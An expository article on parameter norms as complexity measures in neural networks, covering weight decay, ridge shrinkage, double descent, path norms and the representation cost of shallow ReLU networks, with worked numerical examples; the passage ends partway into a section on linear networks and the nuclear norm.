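# Parameter norms as measures of neural network complexity, and whether they track generalisation in small regression experiments

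## What is a parameter norm, and how is it used in training?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs come close to the answers in a set of examples. The parameter norm measures the overall size of the parameters and is the square root of the sum of their squares. Engineers add the squared norm to the quantity that training minimises, which discourages large parameters. This is called weight decay, L2 regularisation or, for linear models in statistics, ridge regression. Theorists compute the norm after training and use it to measure the network's complexity, assuming that if two networks fit the examples equally well, the less complex one will do better on new data.

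### A small regression problem

Both uses are easiest to examine in regression, where the model predicts a number. Each example pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with a target y. The usual assumption is that y = f*(x) + ε, where f* is an unknown function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The aim is to approximate f* from n such examples. A model that reproduces every training target exactly has also reproduced the noise.

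The standard network for small studies has one hidden layer of m units. Unit j multiplies the input by its own weights w_j, adds a constant b_j, and passes the result through the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)+c$$

The vectors w_j are the rows of the hidden weight matrix W, the v_j are the output weights, and b_j and c are the biases, which many small studies omit.

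Under squared loss, the training error is the average of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the n training examples. The test error is the expected squared error on a fresh example, which researchers estimate in practice on data held back from training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A small gap does not guarantee a low test error. For example, a model that outputs the same number for every input has a gap of about zero but usually a high test error.

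A network with more parameters than examples can often interpolate its training data, reaching zero training error by fitting even the noise. The number of parameters does not reliably distinguish good interpolating networks from bad ones. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) gives the standard reason, double descent, in which test error can fall again as a model grows past the point where it fits every example. This is why researchers are interested in the size of the weights rather than their number.

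### The weighted penalty and weight decay

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A network's squared parameter norm is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of its weight matrices, plus the squared biases if an author counts them. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) identifies whether biases are counted as one of two distinctions that matter for which functions a smallest-norm network represents.

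Training with a penalty minimises the training error plus a price on each group of parameters:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\sum_{b}\lambda_b\,\|\theta_b\|^2$$

Here b indexes the parameter blocks (the hidden weights, the output weights and the biases), θ_b holds the parameters in block b, and λ_b ≥ 0 is the penalty weight they share. With no biases and a single λ for both layers, this becomes the objective in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), which studies how a two-layer network's weights keep moving after the network has fitted its data. The network's output is linear in the output weights, so finding the best output weights for a fixed hidden layer is then ridge regression, which has an exact formula.

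Gradient descent moves the parameters in small steps against the slope of the objective. Write η for the learning rate, which sets the step size, and L for the training error. The derivative of λ_b θ² with respect to θ is 2λ_b θ, so a step on block b is

$$\theta_b \;\leftarrow\; \theta_b-\eta\big(\nabla_b L+2\lambda_b\theta_b\big)\;=\;(1-2\eta\lambda_b)\,\theta_b-\eta\nabla_b L$$

Weight decay multiplies every weight in the block by a number slightly below one at each step, then applies the usual gradient update from the data. Without that update, the weights would shrink exponentially towards zero. The penalty and decay descriptions are equivalent for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using the history of its gradients.

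Many papers write λ/2 in front of the squared norm, which changes the factor to 1 − ηλ, so readers need to know the convention to interpret a published penalty weight. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, lets users choose separate settings for different groups of parameters. The documentation for *SGD*, its plain gradient-descent optimiser, describes weight decay as an L2 penalty with a default of zero. In *Optimizer = torch.optim.SGD()*, a reply on the PyTorch user forum, Frank gives a minimal example of block-wise penalties, with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.5 on the weights and none on the biases. Under the λ/2 convention, the penalty multiplies the weights by 0.95 at each step, while only the data loss changes the biases. In the notation above, the weights have λ_b = 0.25.

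*Weight Decay*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a reason not to penalise biases. In a linear model, a bias only shifts the average output to match the average target, so if the targets were temperatures in kelvin, shrinking it would pull every prediction towards zero without making the model more stable. The chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, from the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, warns that penalising biases can cause significant underfitting. It also notes that a separate penalty coefficient for each layer is sometimes desirable, but that people commonly use one shared value because searching for several takes a lot of computation.

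Small weights can help because large weights tend to produce sharp transitions inside the network, so small changes in input cause large changes in output (Reed and Marks, *Neural Smithing*, 1999). *Weight Decay* gives an example with two weights. Suppose a linear model predicts from the readings of two noisy thermometers placed side by side. The weights (1, 1) and (501, −499) have the same sum and give nearly the same prediction whenever the thermometers agree, but the second pair magnifies every small disagreement about five hundredfold. Their squared norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a tiny penalty on the squared norm rules out the second pair.

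Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, added a term to the training loss that they described as a penalty on network complexity, and used it in predicting sunspots and currency exchange rates. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, gave the classic explanation of the sum-of-squares version and credited a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton with the observation that it works.

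Krogh and Hertz began with a linear network of N weights and supposed that some "teacher" weight vector generates the targets. With fewer than N examples, the data constrain only some directions in weight space. Along the others the data gradient is zero, so without a penalty the weights keep their starting values there, which makes predictions on new inputs worse. With a penalty, these components decay as e^(−λt), where t is training time. An arbitrarily small decay therefore selects the smallest-norm weight vector among those that fit the examples perfectly, and Krogh and Hertz state that this is the best choice on average. If the targets carry noise of variance σ², a penalty of the right size also keeps the network from fitting some of that noise. The right size is σ² divided by the mean squared teacher weight, regardless of which inputs the examples contain.

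They claimed less for networks with hidden layers. A small weight decay still picks the smallest-norm point among neighbouring perfect fits, but they conceded that nobody can prove in general that this is the best strategy. They defended it on the grounds that the chosen solution has the smallest complexity "in a loose sense". They tested weight decay on NetTalk, the task of turning English text into phonemes, using a network of about 8,400 weights, 400 to 5,000 training words and 1,000 test words. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on the test words, and lowered the share of wrong phonemes by a smaller proportion.

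### A penalty is not yet a measure

In the NetTalk experiment, Krogh and Hertz compared training with a penalty to training without one. They did not compare the norms of the trained networks, so their result supports weight decay as a method but does not show whether the norm measures complexity. The literature often conflates these two claims. For example, *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026) explains weight decay with the remark that the penalty term represents model complexity, as if the usefulness of weight decay established that the norm measures complexity.

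*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) treats a network's weights as a coded message and measures their complexity by the message's length. If the code assumes that the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and fixed width, the length grows in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. Minimising the length plus the misfit to the data then gives standard weight decay. This measure of complexity depends on a code chosen beforehand, and the argument does not show that shorter messages go with better predictions.

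Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, ask separately whether penalising the squared norm in training yields a better network in a particular setting, and whether a smaller norm is consistently associated with better generalisation across many trained networks. They would expect a quantity with that consistent association to make a promising penalty, but they say a quantity can be a useful penalty without it.

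A regression example from *Weight Decay* shows how the two answers can differ. The model is linear with 200 weights, the true value of every weight is 0.1, and there are 300 noisy training examples. The loss is half the squared error. In one run without a penalty, 50 passes through the data produced a weight norm of 2.03 and a held-out loss of 1.61. With a penalty, the norm was 1.17 and the loss was 0.87, although stopping the unpenalised run after its second pass would have done about as well (0.89). The true weights have norm 1.41 and an expected loss of 0.5, the lowest possible given the noise. A model with all its weights at zero has norm 0 and an expected loss of 1.5. In order of increasing norm, the four losses are 1.5, 0.87, 0.5 and 1.61. The penalty reduced the loss, but the model with the smallest norm has the second-highest loss.

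A norm can also rank networks correctly by generalisation gap without influencing the gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) points out that a training setting may affect both a measure and the gap even if neither affects the other. For example, raising the penalty weight may reduce both the norm and the gap, either because small weights improve generalisation or because the penalty works by another route. A penalty that fails to improve generalisation does not refute the measure either. Adding the term can make the objective harder to minimise, so that the measure never gets small, or gradient descent may already keep the measure small without a penalty.

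*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the point with the support vector machine, a linear classifier. It chooses the smallest weight vector that puts every training point on the correct side of a boundary by a fixed margin. One can prove a guarantee on its error that depends on the norm of the learned weights. But the classifier uses only the sign of its output, so doubling the weights after training changes the norm and the guarantee without changing any prediction. The paper concludes that the norm is an effect of the data and the algorithm interacting. This example does not apply directly to linear regression, where doubling the weights doubles the predictions, but a change of units has a similar effect. *Weight Decay* notes that restating one input in millimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 1,000 and its share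 of the squared norm by a million, for identical predictions. In ReLU networks, one can scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weight down to match without changing the function. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) observes that the same function therefore has versions of arbitrarily large norm.

### The family of measures

The case for measuring a network's complexity by the size of its weights began as a challenge to the older habit of counting them. At the end of the 1980s, Baum and Haussler showed in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* that networks of simple threshold units can predict reliably when the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of weights. In practice, networks did well with far fewer examples. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, offered an explanation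 by showing that if the weights at each unit are small and the network classifies most training examples correctly by a clear margin, there is an upper bound on its error that does not depend on the number of hidden units.

The claim in Bartlett's title, that the size of the weights matters more than their number, has been applied more widely than his theorem supports. The theorem covers classification, not regression, and sigmoid units (smooth and bounded), not ReLUs. It measures the weights at each unit by the sum of their absolute values, not of their squares. His intuition was that small weights keep a sigmoid unit in the nearly straight part of its curve, so the network behaves much like a linear one. He took the result as support for weight decay and early stopping. He was therefore arguing from a measure to a penalty, which is the direction Cheng and colleagues allow.

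Since then theorists have proposed many ways to measure the size of a network's weights. Jiang and colleagues call a quantity a complexity measure if lower values should usually go with a smaller generalisation gap. It may depend on the trained network, the optimiser and the training data, but not on held-out data. A tiny network is enough to show how the main measures differ. It has one input, two hidden ReLU units and no biases, with hidden weights 3 and 4 and output weights 1 and 2. Its output is 1·3x + 2·4x = 11x for positive x and 0 otherwise.

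| Measure | Definition | Value on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm | sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms | 9 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 30 |
| Squared distance from initialisation | the same sum, for trained minus starting weights | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, if training began at hidden weights 2 and 4 and output weights 1 and 1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | layer norms multiplied together | 5 × √5 ≈ 11.2 |
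| Product of spectral norms | the same, with each layer's spectral norm | 5 × √5 ≈ 11.2 |
| Path norm | sum over hidden units of \|output weight\| × norm of incoming weights | 1·3 + 2·4 = 11 |

The parameter norm itself is √30, or about 5.5. Jiang and colleagues use squared norms throughout, so by their definition both products would be 125.

Training starts from random weights that may be large and are unrelated to the data, so some complexity measures use the distance of the trained weights from their initial values instead of their norm. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, start from the observation that the hidden weights often end up close to their initial values, which makes this distance much smaller than the norm. For the output layer the two are about equal, and they keep the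 plain Frobenius norm there.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the example network each layer is a single row or column, for which the spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. They can differ on larger matrices. For instance, a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 5 and spectral norm 4. The product of the layer norms limits how fast the output can change with the input, because each layer stretches what the previous one passes on. In the example network the product is 11.2 and the steepest slope is 11. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a product of this kind, in place of the network's width, to control the error in ReLU regression.

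The path norm is calculated from the products of the weights along each route from input to output. It has two versions, which give different values. The table uses Lei and Xie's version, which for a single input is the sum of the absolute values of these products, or 11 in the example. Jiang and colleagues instead square every weight and then run an input of 1 through the network, which gives 1·9 + 4·16 = 73. Cheng and colleagues take the square root of this, about 8.5. Lei and Xie also define a path norm relative to the starting weights, which replaces each hidden weight with its change during training. With the starting weights in the table, this is 1·1 + 2·0 = 1.

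Authors differ on whether a measure should depend only on the function the network computes. Cheng and colleagues consider it desirable for a measure to stay the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function, as the path norm does. But the path norm can still differ between networks that compute the same function. Adding two hidden units to the example, both with hidden weight 1 but with output weights 5 and −5 respectively, leaves the function unchanged because the units cancel, but raises the path norm from 11 to 21. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* treats this dependence on the representation as what makes the path norm meaningful. That is easier to accept for a penalty, which can act only on the weights and can remove such wasteful pairs during training, than for a measure, since both networks have the same test error.

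## When does a small norm go with low test error in linear regression?

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, so the norm of the fitted weights and the test error have exact formulas. The same formulas apply to the output weights of a one-hidden-layer network whose hidden layer stays fixed. Let the n training inputs be the rows of a matrix X with p columns, one per feature, and the targets be y = Xβ* + ε, where β* contains the true weights and ε is noise of variance σ².

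### How ridge regression shrinks the weights

Ridge regression picks the weights β that minimise a penalised sum of squared errors, and the minimiser has a closed form:

$$\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2,\qquad \hat\beta=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

If the training error is an average over the n examples instead of a sum, nλ replaces λ, as in Bach (2023), *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes ridge regression as adding a little bias in exchange for a possibly large reduction in variance. Bias is the error left after averaging the fits from many noisy training sets, and variance is the scatter of the individual fits around that average.

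The singular value decomposition shows where the shrinkage falls. One can write any X as a sum of terms s_i u_i v_iᵀ. Each v_i is a direction in feature space, each u_i is a matching pattern across the training examples, and the singular value s_i measures how widely the inputs spread along v_i. The matrix XᵀX + λI multiplies v_i by s_i² + λ, while Xᵀy has the component s_i(u_i·y) along v_i. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

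$$\hat\beta=\sum_{s_i>0}\frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+\lambda}\cdot\frac{u_i\cdot y}{s_i}\;v_i$$

The factor (u_i·y)/s_i is the ordinary least-squares estimate along v_i. It is right on average and has variance σ²/s_i². Ridge regression multiplies it by s_i²/(s_i² + λ), a number between 0 and 1. Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that this shrinks the directions with the smallest spread the most. Those are also the directions where noise affects the estimate most.

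As λ goes to zero, every factor goes to 1, and the weights stay at zero in directions where the training inputs do not vary. The limit is the minimum-norm solution, which Krogh and Hertz derived for vanishing weight decay. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the same solution without a penalty, because each step is a linear combination of training inputs.

The sum of the shrinkage factors is the effective number of parameters. For three directions with s_i² equal to 9, 1 and 0.01, and λ = 1, the factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, so the model has about 1.4 effective parameters, compared with 3 without a penalty. The data mostly determine the weight along the widest direction, and the penalty mostly determines it along the narrowest. The same sum measures how strongly the fitted values respond to the targets, because it equals the sum of each fitted value's derivative with respect to its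 own target. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, use this derivative definition for small neural networks, which have no closed-form solution that would give shrinkage factors.

### One coefficient

A single coefficient is enough to show when shrinking helps. Suppose its true value is 1 and the least-squares estimate is right on average with variance 0.25. Multiply the estimate by a factor c. The average now misses by 1 − c, and the variance falls to 0.25c², so the expected squared error is

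$$(1-c)^2+0.25\,c^2$$

The expected squared norm of the shrunken estimate is 1.25c².

| Shrinkage factor c | Expected squared norm | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

As the norm shrinks, the test error falls until c = 0.8 and then rises. The estimates at c = 1 and c = 0.6 have the same test error, although the squared norm is almost three times as large at c = 1.

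For a true coefficient β and estimation variance v, the best shrinkage factor is β²/(β² + v). In ridge regression v = σ²/s², so the penalty that produces this factor is λ = σ²/β². The penalty depends on β but not on the spread s, which agrees with Krogh and Hertz's finding that the right amount of decay does not depend on the inputs. With a variance of 0.25, the best factor is 0.97 for a coefficient of 3 and 0 for a coefficient of 0. Using one λ for all directions is therefore a compromise, and the norm of the resulting estimate does not show which coefficients were shrunk too much or too little.

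Hastie's simulation has 100 examples and 54 features, and noise accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in the targets. The least-squares coefficients are unbiased but have high variance, and a well-chosen ridge penalty brings them much closer to the true values. The James–Stein estimator, a classical method that shrinks all the least-squares coefficients by one common factor, does badly here. Both methods reduce the norm, but only ridge regression does so mostly by shrinking the coefficients along poorly measured directions.

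### Separate penalties and the choice of units

With a penalty weight λ_b for each block of features, the objective becomes

$$\Big\|y-\sum_b X_b\beta_b\Big\|^2+\sum_b\lambda_b\|\beta_b\|^2$$

Ridge regression with a separate penalty λ_b for each group of variables is equivalent to ordinary ridge regression, with λ = 1, on the features Z_b = X_b/√λ_b. If the new weights are γ_b = √λ_b · β_b, then Z_bγ_b equals X_bβ_b, so the predictions stay the same, and the penalty becomes the sum of the ‖γ_b‖². *Better prediction by use of co-data* (Van de Wiel, Lien and colleagues, 2014) uses this substitution to fit models of cancer risk from genetic measurements. In one of the paper's studies, setting each group's penalty according to how informative its variables had been in an earlier study raised the area under the ROC curve from 67% to 74%. This area measures how well a model separates two classes,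 and guessing gives 50%.

Quadrupling the penalty on a block of features has the same effect as halving those features. The shrinkage factors come from the singular values of the rescaled matrix, and their sum is the effective number of parameters. This rescaling fails for a block with no penalty because it would require dividing by zero. Van de Wiel, van Nee and Rauschenberger (2020), in *Fast cross-validation for multi-penalty high-dimensional ridge regression*, handle such a block by first projecting out whatever it can explain. If the intercept is the only unpenalised term, this means subtracting the means from the features and the targets.

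Because rescaling features is equivalent to changing penalties, the plain norm of β has meaning only relative to the scale of the features. *Weight Decay* changed the norm of one model by switching from metres to millimetres, but a change of units can also reverse which of two models has the smaller norm. Suppose model A has weights (3, 1) and model B has weights (1, 2). Their squared norms are 10 and 5, so B looks simpler. If we express the second feature in a unit ten times larger, its values shrink tenfold, and its weights must grow tenfold to keep both models' predictions the same. The squared norms are then 109 and 401, so A looks simpler.

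Units also affect which model a small-norm rule selects. Suppose the only training example has both features equal to 1 and a target of 2. The minimum-norm solution is (1, 1). If the second feature is measured in a unit ten times smaller, its value becomes 10 and the minimum-norm solution becomes about (0.02, 0.198), or (0.02, 1.98) in the old units. Both solutions fit the training example, but they give different predictions on almost every other input.

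Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, computed the minimum-norm linear model that reproduces every training label in MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. On the raw pixels, the norm was about 220 and the test error was 1.2%. When they passed the images through Gabor wavelets, filters that respond to edges of a given size and orientation, before fitting the model, the norm rose to about 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. They concluded that the minimum norm does not predict how well a model generalises.

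That conclusion is right for comparisons between different sets of features, where 220 and 390 are in effect in different units. The same paper contains evidence that the norm is more informative within one set. An interpolating model deliberately built to generalise badly, for example by also fitting random labels on the test images, has a much larger norm than the minimum-norm model on the same features.

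### Double descent

In the standard textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. It first falls, because the model can represent more of the true function, and then rises, because the model fits more of the noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Test error peaks there and then falls a second time. They named the whole curve double descent.

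In their main demonstration, they trained a two-layer network with a frozen random first layer on 10,000 MNIST images, choosing the minimum-norm solution whenever many solutions fitted. Test error and the coefficient norm both peaked at 10,000 random features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, test error fell below the lowest point of the first U. In a second illustration, they fitted ten data points with 40 random ReLU features and then with 4,000. The coefficient norm, rescaled for the number of features, was about 695 for the small model and 159 for the large one, whose curve was visibly smoother.

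The shrinkage formula explains the peak. When p = n, generally only one weight vector fits the data exactly, so the minimum-norm rule makes no difference. X is then square, and some of its singular values are usually tiny. The estimate along each corresponding direction has a very large variance, σ²/s_i², and this noise enters both the weights and the predictions. Adding columns beyond n raises the small singular values. It also reduces the norm needed to fit a given target. For example, producing an output of 2 from one feature equal to 1 requires a weight of 2. With four such features, weights of 0.5 each are enough, and the norm drops from 2 to 1.

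Hastie shows the effect by fitting flexible curves of growing complexity to 100 noisy examples of a nonlinear function of nine variables. The test error climbs to around 2,000 near 100 parameters and then falls. With a well-tuned ridge penalty, the error curve is nearly flat, with its minimum at about 20 parameters, so the peak comes from fitting without a penalty and not from the number of parameters alone. The peak also appears when the number of features is fixed and the amount of data grows. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, with 512 features and almost no penalty, test error rises as the number of examples approaches 512, so more data makes the model worse over that range.

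A second descent need not go lower than the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) worked out when they do for linear models. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the model includes every relevant one, the error is always lowest at a model size below the threshold. Far beyond the threshold, the minimum norm keeps shrinking, but the error approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. With uncorrelated features, a tuned ridge penalty always beats the minimum-norm solution. If instead the true weights line up with the directions in which the inputs vary most, as when many features are noisy readings of a few hidden variables, the error can keep falling as features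 are added, and the best penalty for very large models is zero.

### Test error plotted against the norm

Since the norm and the test error peak together, one might expect the second descent to disappear in a plot of error against norm instead of parameter count. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, derived formulas relating test error to norm and checked them by simulation. They use the squared norm of the fitted weights, averaged over the noise, and their test error excludes the noise variance σ², which no model can remove.

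The simplest case has d uncorrelated features of unit variance and no penalty. Below the threshold (n > d), least squares is unbiased, so the squared norm is ‖β*‖² plus the noise that the model has fitted, and the error is that same fitted noise. Above the threshold (n < d), the n examples reveal only a fraction n/d of the squared true weights. The norm then contains the signal that the model has captured and the noise that it has fitted, while the error contains the signal it has missed and the same noise. In symbols, for large n and d:

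$$\text{missed signal}=\|\beta_*\|^2\Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big),\qquad \text{fitted noise}=\frac{\sigma^2 n}{d-n}\qquad (n<d)$$

For n > d the missed signal is zero and the fitted noise is σ²d/(n − d). Wang and colleagues plotted the case d = 500, ‖β*‖² = 10 and σ² = 1, for which the formulas give these values:

| Examples n | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Squared norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
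| 100 | 8 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 8.25 |
| 250 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 400 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 475 | 0.5 | 19 | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| 525 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 750 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Below the threshold, the test error equals the squared norm minus 10. With correlated features the relationship is still linear, but the slope is different. Above the threshold, the relationship between error and squared norm is a hyperbola. The error falls until the squared norm reaches 9 and then rises, because the growth in the norm comes mostly from captured signal at first and mostly from noise later. The model with the smallest norm, at n = 100, has a higher error than four of the other six. The models at n = 400 and n = 750 both have a squared norm of 12, but the error at n = 400 is three times as large.

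With a well-chosen penalty, test error falls as the norm grows, the reverse of the usual expectation. The best λ in this example is dσ²/‖β*‖² = 50, the noise variance divided by the mean squared true weight. At that λ, Wang and colleagues' formula reduces to an error of 10 minus the squared norm. At n = 500, where the unpenalised error blows up, the tuned model has a squared norm of about 7.3 and an error of 2.7. At n = 1,000 the figures are 9.2 and 0.84. More data lets the model keep more of the signal, so its weights grow as its predictions improve.

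Their random-feature experiments are closer to a neural network. A hidden layer of p random features stays frozen while ridge regression with a small penalty fits the output weights. Here n is fixed at 100 examples, with noise of variance 0.01, and p varies. The test error shows double descent as p increases, with its peak at p = 100, and the norm also peaks there. When the error is plotted against the norm, it forms two branches. The branch with fewer features than examples is U-shaped. On the branch with more features than examples, error rises almost in a straight line with the norm, so the model with the smallest norm on that branch also has the lowest error. Unlike the linear model, a random-feature model with fewer features than examples cannot represent the whole target. Adding the first few features therefore raises the norm and lowers the error, which produces the left arm of the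 U.

Both branches cover many of the same norms, and at a given norm the model with more features than examples has the lower error. Wang and colleagues present this as a general advantage of over-parameterisation, but their own formula for uncorrelated linear regression gives the opposite order. Of the two models with squared norm 12, the one with the smaller ratio of features to examples has the lower test error, because below the threshold the linear model misses no signal. Which model has the lower error at equal norm depends on whether a small model can represent the target, so the norm is a reliable guide to test error only if one also knows which side of the threshold the model is on.

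The slope of the straight line above the threshold also depends on the amount of data. For the feature distribution in these experiments, their approximation gives a slope of about 0.004 at n = 100, and doubling n divides it by about 2.8, so a norm that indicates a poor model on one dataset may be harmless on a larger one. If the number of features grows much more slowly than the number of examples, the relationship reverses. With the same distribution, a small enough penalty and p growing more slowly than about n to the power 0.45, the error shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth power of the squared norm. The missing signal dominates the error in this regime, so larger weights indicate a better fit.

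Wang and colleagues also plotted test error against the effective number of parameters and still found double descent. The effective number depends on the inputs and the penalty but not on the targets, so it is identical for a simple target and for pure noise on the same inputs. They prefer the norm because it depends on the targets, though they do not claim that it is the best measure of capacity. Their results apply to models in which only one layer learns. When they trained both layers of two-layer networks, the Frobenius norm kept growing with width even as the test error fell.

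## What property of the learned function does the parameter norm measure?

In linear regression on fixed features, if no feature is a linear combination of the others, each function has only one set of weights, so the weight norm is a property of the function. With a hidden layer, many different sets of weights can compute the same function, so the function no longer determines the norm. For example, the earlier small ReLU network with hidden weights 3 and 4 and output weights 1 and 2 outputs 11x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the second unit's hidden weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes them to 40 and 0.2. The unit still contributes 8x for positive x and every prediction stays the same, but the squared norm rises from 30 to about 1,610.

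If a ReLU unit's incoming weights are multiplied by any positive c and its output weight is divided by c, the network computes the same function, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). This is the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. If the unit has a bias, the bias must also be multiplied by c.

The norm of one particular set of weights therefore does not describe the function, but the smallest norm among all the weights that compute it does. To find that minimum for the example, start from (|a| − |w|)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to

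$$a^2+w^2\;\ge\;2\,|a\,w|$$

with equality when a and w have the same size. Rescaling a unit leaves the product of its weights alone, so a unit with weights 3 and 1 can reduce its share of the squared norm from 10 to 6 by making both weights √3. The unit with weights 4 and 2 can go from 20 to 16. The total is 22, twice the path norm. No other bias-free network for this function does better, because the products aw of the units active for positive x must add up to 11.

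| Weights (hidden, output) of each unit | Squared norm | Path norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (4, 2) | 30 | 11 |
| (3, 1) and (40, 0.2) | 1,610 | 11 |
| (3, 1), (4, 2), (1, 5) and (1, −5) | 82 | 21 |
| (√3, √3) and (√8, √8) | 22 | 11 |
| (√11, √11) | 22 | 11 |

All five networks compute the same function. The third contains the cancelling pair of units that raised the path norm earlier. Rescaling can reduce that network's squared norm only to 42 while the pair remains.

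Training with a penalty removes the imbalance. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, describe a "neural balance theorem": at a minimum of the training error plus a squared-norm penalty, every ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm. If the norms differed, rescaling the weights would lower the penalty without changing the fit. The result assumes that the biases are not penalised and that all layers share one penalty coefficient, since unequal coefficients would change the ratio between the two norms. At such a minimum, the squared norm of a one-hidden-layer network is twice its path norm. If a network is trained without a penalty, or stopped before it reaches a minimum, part of its norm may come from imbalance.

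### How a squared penalty removes units

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) uses the same inequality to prove that squared penalties on both layers are equivalent to penalising the sum of the absolute values of the output weights, with the norm of each unit's incoming weights held to at most 1. Statisticians call this absolute-value penalty the lasso, and it behaves differently from ridge regression.

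A single unit shows the difference. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and a positive target z, so the prediction is the product vw of the output and hidden weights. The objective is

$$(z-vw)^2+\lambda\,(v^2+w^2)$$

Once the weights balance, the penalty is 2λ|vw|, and the best prediction is z − λ if z exceeds λ and 0 otherwise. Ridge regression with one weight and penalty λ predicts z/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5 and z = 3, the two-layer model predicts 2.5 and ridge regression 2. With z = 0.4, the two-layer model predicts 0 and ridge regression about 0.27. Ridge regression shrinks every coefficient by the same factor and never removes one, while the same squared penalty on two layers subtracts a fixed amount and sets the output of weak units to zero.

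### The cost of a function

The representation cost of a function is the smallest squared parameter norm with which a given kind of network can compute it. Most papers on the subject halve the squared norm, which cancels the 2 in the inequality above, and the figures from here on follow them:

$$R(f)=\min_{\theta:\;f_\theta=f}\;\tfrac12\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The example function then has a representation cost of 11. For one hidden layer with unpenalised biases, the representation cost is the smallest path norm of any network that computes the function, so it excludes cancelling pairs and other redundancy.

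All parameters that compute the same function f have the same training error, so a minimiser of the penalised loss must have the smallest ½‖θ‖² among them, which is R(f). The minimum of the training error plus λ·½‖θ‖² over parameters therefore equals the minimum of the training error plus λR(f) over functions. This equality concerns global minima, and gradient descent may stop elsewhere.

A finite ReLU network with one input computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so it can't compute a smooth curve exactly. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) extends the definition to smooth functions by taking the lowest norm in the limit as networks with any number of units approximate the function ever more closely. The extended definition also covers finite networks, because N + 1 hidden units are enough to reach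 the global minimum on N data points.

Neyshabur and colleagues came to think in these terms after training ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, without any penalty. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to reach zero training error, yet the test error kept falling as they added more. They suggested that the training algorithm was biased towards solutions of low norm, and that extra units help because they allow a fit with a smaller norm. The experiment shows that something other than the number of units limited the complexity of these networks, but it doesn't establish that this was the norm.

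### Linear networks and the nuclear norm

Their model for this idea was a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU, which computes y = VUᵀx and is therefore just a matrix W = VUᵀ. Its representation cost is a known quantity, the nuclear norm (or trace norm), which is the sum of the matrix's singular values:

$$\min_{W=VU^\top}\tfrac12\big(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\big)=\sum_i s_i$$

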